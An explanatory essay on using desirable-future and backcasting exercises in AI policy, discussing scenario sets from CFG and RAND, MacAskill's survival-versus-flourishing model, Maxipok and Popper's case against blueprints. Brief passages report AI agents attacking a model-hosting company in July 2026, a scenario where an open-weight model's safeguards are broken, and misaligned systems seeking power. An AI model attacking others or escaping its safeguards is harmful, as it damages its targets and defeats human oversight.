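# Envisioning desirable futures under advanced AI as a policy exercise

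## What is a desirable-future exercise, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A desirable-future exercise is a form of policy planning in which people describe a future they want and would steer towards, usually decades away, and then reason back from it to decisions that someone has to make now. Energy and environmental planners have worked this way since the 1970s. Applying the method to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent, and it departs from most AI policy, which tends to list outcomes to prevent. Participants may later revise the future they describe. It may also be an intermediate stage, such as the philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that proves to be.

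Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. Definitions vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, defines it more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may mean different things by it.

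### How fast should frontier AI advance?

Governments can speed up frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) by subsidising data centres, or slow it down by capping the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Engineers can estimate how much each measure would change the pace, but whether the resulting pace is too fast or too slow depends on the future people want. Someone who wants AI to cure the diseases of old age within her parents' lifetime will measure each year of delay in deaths. Someone who wants parliaments and courts to remain in charge will ask how quickly those institutions can learn to supervise the technology, and will probably want to go slower. These two people may disagree about the pace even if they agree on every forecast. The goal of avoiding catastrophe is not enough to determine the right pace, because a permanent halt would also avoid an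 AI catastrophe, and anyone who rejects a permanent halt does so because of something they want AI to bring about.

Formal models of rivalry show the same dependence. RAND has compared the race to AGI to the prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China could each push ahead for fear that the other will gain a decisive edge, or both could conclude that the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes several such games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse or loss of control, to the games could create conditions for cooperation.

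An invented example shows how the value countries put on the outcome of a race can affect whether they race. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1. Now suppose that any race, by one country or both, also takes 2 points from each country because of the danger it creates. If the other country slows down, racing now gives 2 points and slowing down gives 3. If the other country races, racing is still better, at −1 instead of −2. Mutual restraint is now stable, although mutual racing is too. The countries have the same options in both games but value the outcome of a race differently, and that value has to come from outside the model.

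The question is pressing now because decisions may come before forecasters agree. On 27 August 2026, CNAS wrote that continued steady progress in AI had fed forecasts of AGI in the near to medium term, and that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received comparatively little rigorous attention. It studied the consequences of AGI but declined to judge whether or when AGI would emerge. Studying the consequences first seems right. "Near to medium term" is vague, and the forecasts may be wrong, but a government that waits for a firm date has in practice chosen whatever pace the developers set.

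### Forecasts, scenarios and backcasting

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts studies of the future by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. Pavel and colleagues, for example, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines will automate all human tasks by 2047. A minister can use this to judge how fast AI is likely to advance, but not how fast it should advance. Government policy also helps determine that pace, so a forecaster who advises a government must also predict what the government will do with the advice.

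An exploratory scenario is a story about what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it to, that planners write to test their plans. They usually write several that differ widely. In one, AI systems might take over AI research, so that years of progress take months, while in another, progress stalls. The planners then consider how a proposed rule, such as a licence for the largest training runs, could fail in each story.

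A normative scenario is a story of what should happen, meant to guide choices. It might describe a 2045 in which AI has made good medical care cheap everywhere and elected governments can still switch off any AI system. That scenario helps policymakers judge how fast AI should be developed. Development should not outrun the ability to switch systems off, but within that limit, delay leaves more illness untreated. Not everyone uses the term this way. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, point out that a normative scenario in the sense of Börjeson and colleagues takes its target as given, whereas calling a future "preferable" means judging the target. The difference matters because a ministry could commission a competent study of how to reach AGI by 2030 without anybody asking whether AGI by 2030 is a good idea.

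Backcasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that could lead there. For example, if governments are to be able to switch off any AI system in 2045, inspectors must be able to locate every large system some years earlier, perhaps by 2038. That probably requires an agreement on access to data centres by the early 2030s. It also requires that developers not learn to hide or disperse powerful systems before the agreement takes effect. The dates are made up, but the exercise gives policymakers the kind of result they need, a constraint on the next few years that follows from a stated goal.

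These approaches mix in practice. Van Notten et al. (2003) treat whether a scenario includes norms and which direction it reasons in as separate dimensions, and note that hybrid forms are common. An author can tell a hopeful story forwards from the present, which makes it normative without any backcasting. An author can also backcast from a disaster. Kishita and colleagues allow for undesirable endpoints, and Kok et al. (2011) observe that backcasting scenarios tend to be either optimistic or pessimistic. A planner who works back from a disaster learns which steps to prevent, but may still not know what future to aim for.

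### Two sets of exploratory scenarios

The best-known recent scenario sets on advanced AI are mostly exploratory. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five stories, each with two endings. The stories differ in whether AI capability grows rapidly through automated research or more gradually, and in whether one actor dominates development or many compete. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and a leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, investment collapses, and people have time to adapt to useful, cheap and modest tools. In the other the run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable "open-weight" model that anyone can download. In December 2027 a research collective breaks that model's safeguards, and automated hacking then overwhelms shops and town governments. The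 purpose of the exercise is to find out how a policy would fare in different futures. A permissive rule on open-weight models, for example, looks sensible in the first ending and reckless in the second.

To build its scenarios, CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and cut them to nine, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It calls the results "not predictive" and stopped updating them in April 2025. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress flattens further by late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the steady progress that CNAS reported that August.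 This mismatch would be an error in a forecast, but it only makes an exploratory scenario less useful for testing plans.

A more serious limitation is that CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of stories had to stay manageable, not because such futures are unlikely. This is reasonable for a stress test, but it means that a reader cannot take the balance of good and bad stories as evidence of how likely good and bad futures are.

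Pavel and colleagues arrive at eight scenarios by crossing two kinds of AGI development, centralised and decentralised, with four geopolitical results: AGI empowers the United States, it empowers American adversaries, it weakens both, or its development halts. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews. They selected for impact over likelihood, on the ground that a small chance of an extreme outcome can justify preparation, and they concede that interviewing mainly AI experts may have tilted the stories towards technical matters. In a more theatrical variant of the approach, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises in which participants respond to an AGI crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. (RAND has also held a backcasting workshop, which is a different sort of exercise.)

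Neither scenario set specifies a future to aim for, but the RAND set is not entirely neutral because it sorts outcomes by whether they favour the United States. A Chinese official could find all eight scenarios plausible and still reverse the ranking.

### The futures cone

Futurists often use a cone to show how likely and wanted futures relate. The tip is the present, and the cone widens over time as the range of things that may happen grows. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the four usual classes of futures to a 1978 taxonomy by Norman Henchey, and an early cone diagram to Charles Taylor in 1990. Possible futures are those that might happen, perhaps using knowledge we don't yet have (Voros's example is warp drive). Plausible futures could happen given our current understanding of how the world works. Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because they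 continue current trends. These three classes are nested, with probable futures near the centre.

Unlike the other classes, preferable futures rest on a value judgement, so they can lie anywhere in the cone. People may want a future that is coming anyway, or one that others consider absurd. All the classes reflect people's present judgements, which change over time. For example, the Moon landing was once preposterous, in Voros's terms, but it has since happened. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a workshop at Georgetown University in which students and faculty mapped AI futures of all four kinds and drafted basic policies for each.

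Catastrophic futures belong to the class Voros calls "un-preferred", the counterpart of the preferable class, which contains futures that people think should never be allowed to happen. Like preferable futures, they can be probable or improbable. An AI catastrophe need not be probable to be worth planning for, which is the reasoning behind the RAND selection.

Voros's classes do not include tolerable futures. One workable definition of a tolerable future is one that each main party would accept rather than fight, even if none ranks it first. If each party marks the area of the cone containing the futures it would accept, the tolerable ones lie where all the areas overlap. These areas can overlap even when the parties' favourite futures have nothing in common, which makes the concept useful for rivals. One difficulty is that what a party will accept depends on what it expects otherwise, so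 a government that is confident of winning a race to AGI will mark a smaller area than one that expects to lose. Another is that the definition counts only the main parties, so a future could be tolerable to Washington and Beijing but dreadful for a third country.

In a comment on Voros's account of the cone, John Verdon objected that probabilities make sense only when the range of outcomes is known in advance, as with dice, and that a cone suggests smooth, linear change. Both objections apply with some force to AI, where much of the disagreement is about whether AI progress will speed up further progress. The cone does not measure anything and is probably best used to ask which kind of claim somebody is making.

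### Where backcasting came from

Backcasting grew out of arguments about energy. According to *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, analysts of "soft energy paths" after the oil shocks of the 1970s started from a desirable energy system and asked how feasible it was. The American analyst Amory Lovins called this backwards-looking analysis. John Robinson, working in Canada, gave it its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). His method was to set policy goals and then determine how to meet them.

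Robinson chose not to start from the most likely future partly out of distrust of forecasts. Another 1982 paper by Robinson discussed the methodological and institutional biases in forecasts of energy supply and demand. According to a passage by Vergragt and Quist, reproduced in Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting*, backcasters objected that the usual forecasts extrapolated trends, assumed that demand would keep rising, and disregarded renewable energy and conservation. Such a forecast can help bring about the demand it predicts, because a utility that expects demand to double will build power stations to meet it and will then want to sell the power.

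The other reason is that Robinson wanted to know "how desirable futures can be attained", which depends on whether a future is physically feasible and which policies it would require (The Cynefin Co, *Backcasting*, 2012). How likely that future is on present trends is a separate question, and it may be unlikely only because nobody has tried to bring it about. When the trend itself is the problem, the most likely future is a poor place to start. Mander et al. (2008), citing Robinson among others, say that climate change calls for responses that shift society away from long-term trends. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for horizons of 20 to 100 years, which leaves time to replace much of the infrastructure.

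His procedure has six steps. The analyst determines the objectives, turns them into specific goals, constraints and targets, describes the present system, specifies the variables outside the system, develops the scenario, and examines its impacts.

An application to the Danish region of Zealand shows the benefit of working backward from a goal. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) starts from the goal that the region should run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Energy demand was projected to rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, while local renewable sources could provide only 129. The goal would be out of reach if demand followed that projection. Working back from the goal, the researchers looked for changes that would make it possible and found that savings and efficiency measures could cut 2050 demand to 75 petajoules. This made the goal feasible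 on paper, provided the savings were achieved. The analysis still used the forecast, to measure the gap that those changes had to close.

Since the early 1990s, backcasters have increasingly involved citizens and other interested parties in choosing the goal. Kishita and colleagues count 753 papers on the method between 1973 and 2022. It is less certain whether the method carries over to AI. The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, notes that backcasting usually deals with problems such as energy, where scientists and engineers can establish objectively whether the steps are feasible even if the politics are uncertain. The politics were uncertain in Zealand too, because the region had no significant formal authority over energy planning and would have depended on municipalities, utilities and state agencies to carry out the plan. Most people who write AI futures also lack formal authority and would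 depend on others to carry out their plans. Energy planners can at least measure their steps in petajoules and add them up, but there is no agreed unit for human control over AI, so a backcaster has to argue that the steps towards it are feasible.

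## Why describe good futures when catastrophe is the urgent problem?

The usual objection to describing good futures now is that planners should first deal with the risk that AI kills everyone or puts a small group permanently in charge, and let people decide what to do next once that danger has passed. Four arguments, not all equally strong, support starting now.

### "Not a catastrophe" covers too much

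Avoiding catastrophe is not enough of an aim to guide policy, because futures without a catastrophe differ enormously. A handful of companies could own nearly everything while everybody else lives on what they choose to give away, or citizens could share the gains and be able to vote out the people who run the AI systems. Today's policies affect which of these futures arrives, so anyone choosing between policies needs a further aim that ranks such futures. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay that sorts proposals for good futures into clusters, compares the problem to navigation and argues that nobody can steer by negation alone, because the space of "not catastrophe" is too vast.

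Suppose a government can license either one national AI developer or five competing companies, and its advisers expect the same risk of disaster from both. The government still has to choose, but the goal of avoiding disaster gives it no reason to prefer either option.

Defenders of catastrophe-first planning can cite Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. The rule gives clear guidance whenever options differ in risk. It is also good guidance if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since the differences among acceptable futures would then be too small to matter.

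*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, calls that picture Dichotomy and rejects it. One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is morally best and do it. In reply, the paper describes a dictator who controls a stable global regime. That society could be anything from dreadful to superb, depending on what the dictator wants, and a dictator who learned what was right might not care.

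Forethought also describes a case in which Maxipok leads to the worse choice. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a future that survives without a world government is worth 1, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and accepting has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Somebody who follows Maxipok must still accept. Forethought stipulates the 5 percent, and no real government could estimate such a loss with any precision, but the example shows that removing a small risk of extinction can lower the expected value of the future.

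A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same theme, suggested that most lock-ins with lasting effects might leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, and the two approaches would disagree less often. This seems plausible, but judging whether an arrangement forfeits nine tenths of the future's value requires some idea of what a good future contains. Planners therefore need such an idea to guard against existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though not to guard against extinction alone.

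The argument from negation is sound but limited. The further aim could be a short list of conditions, such as keeping power divided and decisions reversible, and the argument does not show that a detailed picture would be more useful.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts numbers on the difference between a future that avoids catastrophe and a very good one. He treats the expected value of the future as a product:

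expected value = S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if it does. F is expressed as a fraction of the value of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future that scores 0.10 could still be wonderful by present standards.

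MacAskill argues that flourishing is a larger problem than survival because it has more room for improvement, and so more value at stake. His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are a 0.8 chance of survival (S) and a future worth 0.10 of the best feasible one if humanity survives (F). The expected value is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, as would keeping S at 0.8 and raising F from 0.10 to 0.125. Reaching the best feasible future whenever humanity survives would raise it to 0.8. This gain of 0.72 is 36 times the 0.02 gained by making survival certain.

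Other estimates give quite different results:

| S | F | Expected value | Gain if survival is certain | Gain if F rises to 1 | F needed to match certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | out of reach |

If the chance of survival, S, is only 0.5, making survival certain doubles the expected value, and F would have to double to 0.20 to achieve the same gain. The largest possible gain from flourishing is then 9 times the largest gain from survival, down from 36. In general, the gain from flourishing, S × (1 − F), exceeds the gain from survival, F × (1 − S), whenever S is greater than F. With F at 0.10, the two gains are equal when S is also 0.10. Greg Colbourn, an advocate of a global moratorium on AI, puts the chance of survival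 at roughly that level. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate, he estimated a chance of about 90 percent that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century if there is no moratorium.

Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the risk of extinction at about 4 percent, a survey of superforecasters, who put it at 1 percent, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put total existential risk this century at 16 percent. Only Ord's figure corresponds to S, because the other two cover only extinction, and the world could lose nearly all its value without anyone going extinct. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the paper argued that nobody who looks at AI in detail can put the risk of disaster below 10 percent. The commenter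 may be right, but the table shows that even a 50 percent risk leaves flourishing as the larger problem if F is 0.10, so the comparison depends more on the estimate of F than on the estimate of risk.

That estimate is the less certain of the two. F may be low because the value of a future may depend on many things going right together. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of ten factors that each reach 90 percent of their ideal level, which multiply to only about 35 percent of the ideal. The common-sense view that value has an upper limit supports a higher F. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with war over and nature restored, which many people would call nearly as good as a future could be. If they are right, and humanity is likely to get there, F is high and survival becomes the larger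 problem, as in the last row of the table.

MacAskill is himself drawn to this view. In the symposium he considered giving up a guaranteed utopia for a gamble with a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a utopia twenty times the size. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble's expected value is twice that of the guaranteed utopia (0.1 × 20 = 2), yet he thought taking it would be problematic. He added that the alternatives also have serious problems and that he isn't excited about any positive theory. The figure of 0.10 therefore depends on an unsettled question in ethics.

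The model also assumes that a future in which humanity fails to survive is worth roughly nothing, that F is positive, and that the chance of surviving later centuries is fixed. It places almost all value in the far future, which suits a philanthropist who takes the long view better than a government. A government answers to people alive now, and their deaths in a catastrophe would matter a great deal to it. MacAskill acknowledges that special obligations to the present generation usually favour work on survival.

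S and F may also be linked. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. Someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has probably done so in the badly run world, where 95 percent of such catastrophes occur. The expected value of F after the rescue is then only 1.9 percent, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the 10 percent average across the two worlds would suggest. The numbers are invented, but such a link would matter to anyone who expects to save the world first and improve it afterwards.

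The largest gains in the table come from solving a problem completely, which nobody can do, so a practical comparison depends on how far the same effort would move S and F. At S = 0.8 and F = 0.10, raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one point. A given budget is therefore better spent on flourishing if it would raise F by more than an eighth as much as it would raise S. At S = 0.5, with F unchanged, the threshold is a fifth. Nobody has measured how far any budget would move either of them.

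### What markets and rivalry would choose

The argument from defaults is that some futures are better than others and ordinary processes won't lead to a good one. Companies will build the AI that sells, and governments will build the AI that keeps rivals from getting ahead. Neither process selects the future that people would choose if asked, and advanced AI may make the result hard to reverse. So a society that wants a particular kind of future has to say what it wants and act on it, or accept whatever competition produces.

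Writing on American AI policy gives some support to the case for describing good futures. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), complains that most proposals amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting to events, although anyone who regulates or reacts needs to know what they are aiming for. Chivvis and Kahl (2025), in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, ask what it would mean to beat China in AI. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, recommends that American strategy start from a clear definition of success. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, observes that Washington wants to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict.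 Officials who hold all three still need some way to decide which to sacrifice.

Researchers who study life after AGI have not filled the gap. The computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. He hoped it would make more people realise that there is still "basically no plan or positive vision out there" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). According to *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. Property rights might protect people who own land or shares, but they would do little for someone who lives on her wages once AI can do her job for less.

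The argument is weaker where it implies that defaults are generally bad. Alexander himself says that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. Markets have served ordinary people fairly well, partly because those people had wages to spend and labour to withhold. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. The argument from defaults is therefore much weaker unless AI replaces most labour, which would make the past record of markets a poor guide.

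Stating an aim also does not by itself get two governments out of a prisoner's dilemma. *How to Make the Future Better* offers some hope because each side would probably find out if the other sped up, which makes the game a repeated one, where cooperation is easier. The United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year, for example, and China could check whether it kept the pledge and make a similar one. A shared aim would help both sides decide what to pledge, but the pledges would mean little if neither side could check them.

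Who states the aim also matters. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, offered the symposium what he called a cynical view, that attempts to change humanity's long-term trajectory are power grabs by people with a certain set of values. This is a fair warning about any small group that describes a future for everyone else. But leaving the aim unstated does not prevent such a power grab. Whoever builds a superintelligence must decide whose instructions it will follow, and Forethought thinks the most obvious approach would give final authority to the project's own governing board. If the aim is published, outsiders can at least object to it before the system exists.

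### A plan for the crisis

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends "on the ideas that are lying around" (quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). Alexander's stronger paraphrase is that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready when the crisis comes. He says that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released Plan A in this spirit. Plan A is a year-by-year account of good American decisions about AI.

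The argument is that big changes in AI policy will probably come during a crisis, when officials have no time to devise a policy from scratch and will pick one that somebody has already worked out. People who want a particular future should therefore have their plan ready before then. Friedman's opponents accept this reasoning too. *Ideas Lying Around* (Pluralistic, 2023) calls him a monster who was nevertheless right about this. The argument doesn't depend on his "only", which is surely too strong, since legislatures also pass important laws in quiet years.

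The evidence comes mostly from selected cases. *You (yes, you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo from early 2026, recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the American government turned existing reports on intelligence and law enforcement into law. In the 2008 financial crisis, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, could draw on years of academic work on financial panics and the Great Depression. An idea that is ready can still be a bad one, and the memo gives the example of the government picking Iraq as an enemy after the 2001 attacks on the basis of past history.

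Nobody seems to have counted the plans that were ready when a crisis came but that officials ignored. A commenter on the memo offers a possible example from 2008, when economists called for a stimulus several times larger than the one Congress passed. The commenter also notes that the New Deal began three and a half years after the crash of 1929, which suggests that some crises do leave time to think.

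The memo recommends that every AI organisation write detailed instructions for the one to three crises it considers most likely, update them twice a year, and ask what it will wish it had done by the time a crisis arrives. This is a small backcasting exercise, although it starts from an emergency. The author reports hearing that such planning was very helpful in the response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a much smaller event than the crises the memo addresses.

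Even if the reasoning is right, it supports only having a plan, which need not describe a desirable future. Instructions for shutting down a rogue AI system within 48 hours would satisfy Friedman. Institutions that focus on risk also recommend planning ahead. CNAS (2025) recommended contingency planning for AI risk scenarios so that policy could move quickly, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

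A description of a desirable future can help officials decide what emergency measures are for and when they should end. Another commenter on the memo imagines that someone releases an open-source model capable of hacking on its own. The public demands a ban on open-source AI, politicians treat the release as a security problem, and concern about misaligned AI gets crowded out. Officials who already knew what they wanted from AI over the next decade could better judge how long such a ban should last and what should replace it. Otherwise, an emergency rule may become permanent because nobody had planned what would follow it.

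### The case for catastrophe first

People agree more easily on which futures to avoid than on which to pursue. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* favours more work on positive visions, but concedes that they require judgements on which people extensively disagree, while nearly all value systems condemn mass suffering and extinction. A coalition against extinction can therefore include people who would fight over what kind of future should follow.

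MacAskill accepts that the demand for survival is potentially huge. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. From this, he calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Tremlett doubted that a value used for small trade-offs can be extrapolated this far, and he is probably right about the figure. But the comparison between demand for survival and demand for flourishing hardly depends on it, because there is very little public demand for, say, fair rules on the use of resources outside the solar system.

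People who agree that extinction would be a disaster may still disagree about which other futures would be disasters. Some proposals have a superintelligence work out what humanity would want on reflection and then bring it about. A liberal who thinks that nobody may impose values on others could call that outcome domination. A coalition that never discusses good futures may discover this disagreement only when a developer is about to build the system.

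MacAskill calls it the strongest argument against his position that work on flourishing may achieve less than work on survival. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on AI alignment, but rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space resources require governments to act, often together. Many of these questions will also arise later than the threats to survival, so early work may prove irrelevant. And a new field takes years to mature, by which time superintelligence may already exist. MacAskill thinks the work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

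He roughly estimates that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. He treats the last two as cancelling out. Taken literally, these estimates would make flourishing about 100 times more important, but he claims only that its importance is at least comparable. That caution seems wise, since he calls one of the estimates a guesstimate.

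Work to prevent AI takeover is one encouraging precedent. A decade ago it looked so speculative that he doubted it could achieve much, but it has since become an established field with dozens of organisations. Still, other fields that looked equally speculative may have achieved nothing, and people are less likely to remember those.

In the symposium, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a different difficulty, which is that efforts to improve the far future may have no lasting effect unless some event locks in their results. Extinction is permanent, but later generations can undo changes to values and institutions. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, for instance because AGI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about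 it much. Much of the case for flourishing depends on which of them is right, and neither offered evidence that would settle it.

Security planners also put catastrophe first, but for a different reason. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that AI could surprise American policymakers this decade, as the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind those events, but they mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those forces could take. CNAS (2025) similarly holds that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes despite uncertainty about AGI.

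This rule is hard to fault for preparing emergency responses, but it is not enough to decide how fast AI should advance. Besides preparing for the worst case, Chorev and Predd want steps that "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", a positive aim that deserves as much scrutiny as any other. RAND, where both published the essay's summary, also held a backcasting workshop on hopeful AI outcomes with the Long Run Institute in June 2024 (RAND, 2025).

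Finally, a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that if existential risk is especially high in the coming years, people should reduce it first and turn to flourishing later. The reply accepted the basic point but called the case for postponement overstated. Postponement works only if the important choices about flourishing come after the danger has passed. Decisions about who controls superintelligence probably won't, because developers have to make them while they are building it.

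### Where the approaches compete and where they agree

A workshop to describe a desirable future takes a few dozen people a few days, which is trivial compared with the budget of an alignment laboratory. Trying to bring that future about competes seriously with efforts to prevent catastrophe, because it requires experienced researchers and, above all, the attention of politicians who may have time for only one AI bill a year.

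Some policies also serve one goal at the expense of the other. The clearest examples are policies that concentrate power. *How to Make the Future Better* considers letting one country build a large lead so that it can slow down at the crucial moment without losing its advantage. That might reduce the danger of a reckless race, but it could also produce a single extremely powerful project and, eventually, an autocracy. People who fear the most extreme misuse will tolerate more concentration than people who fear lock-in.

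Expiry dates raise a similar problem. Forethought wants major new laws and institutions on AI to lapse unless governments renew them, so that the present generation does not bind its successors. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements. These helped persuade other countries to join, and negotiations for a permanent settlement began after five years. Expiry dates seem sensible for laws on the rights of AI systems, a subject people know very little about. But if a treaty limiting dangerous training runs lapsed, the danger could return the same day. Alexander notes that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026.

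Elsewhere the two approaches recommend the same measures. Forethought wants developers to test AI systems for secret loyalties and to tighten information security so that even senior executives have limited access. It proposes these measures to prevent coups, but they would also make it harder for a misaligned system to gain power or for thieves to steal a dangerous model. Slowing down a period of rapid AI self-improvement would give both safety researchers and parliaments more time. Tools that help people establish facts and negotiate agreements look useful under nearly every vision in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, and they would be just as useful in an emergency. Legislators can fund such tools without deciding whether survival or flourishing comes first, but they would need to decide that when voting on whether to merge the country's AI companies into a single national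 project.

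## How definite should a vision be, and what has been proposed?

Legislators deciding whether to merge their country's AI companies need some idea of the future they want, but not necessarily a complete one. They could judge the merger by any of four standards. If they have an ideal end state in mind, they ask whether the merger brings it closer. If they prefer piecemeal repair, they ask which urgent problem the merger would solve and don't consider the distant future. If they aim for a waystation, they ask whether a society with a single AI company would be well placed to work out where to go next. If they want a tolerable settlement, they ask whether everyone strong enough to wreck it would accept it.

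Aiming for an ideal end state gives planners the most guidance, but they must know what a perfect society looks like and get everyone else to accept it. Aiming for a tolerable settlement requires much less knowledge and agreement. It also protects less well against a poor future, since rivals can settle on something mediocre and keep it for centuries.

### Popper's case against blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against ideal end states in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He attacked "utopian engineering", the attempt to remake a whole society from a blueprint. This approach is appealing because rational action needs a goal, so rational politics seems to need a complete picture of the society it should produce.

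Popper objected that rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so planners need enough power to override them. A blueprint for the whole of society therefore "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", in a passage quoted in the 1951 review *The Politics of Democracy*. Rulers that powerful tend to silence their critics, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that they then no longer learn when their plan is failing.

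The work would also outlast the people who began it, and their successors may prefer a different blueprint. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) uses London's Elizabeth Line, a single railway 42 kilometres long, to illustrate how long such work can take. Planners first suggested the ideas behind it in 1919, and it opened in 2022.

Popper's most important objection is that nobody has enough experience of remaking whole societies to predict the results, so planners have to improvise when surprised. Because people do not behave as the plan requires, he argues, the planners end up trying to change the people to suit the plan.

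Soviet history supports Popper. The authorities told funeral directors how many coffins to make each year, and the directors had to make that many even if fewer people died. Chandeliers grew dangerously heavy because planners judged factories by how much raw material they used. Collectivising agriculture led to some 10 million deaths. Yet when Popper wrote the book, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. This is awkward for his theory, because it suggests that even a careful observer may not recognise utopian engineering while it is happening.

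Advanced AI would probably make some of these dangers worse. Rulers with automated armies and workforces would need less cooperation from the people they burden. AI that kept enforcing a ruler's blueprint after his death would remove the problem of succession, but it would also make his mistakes permanent.

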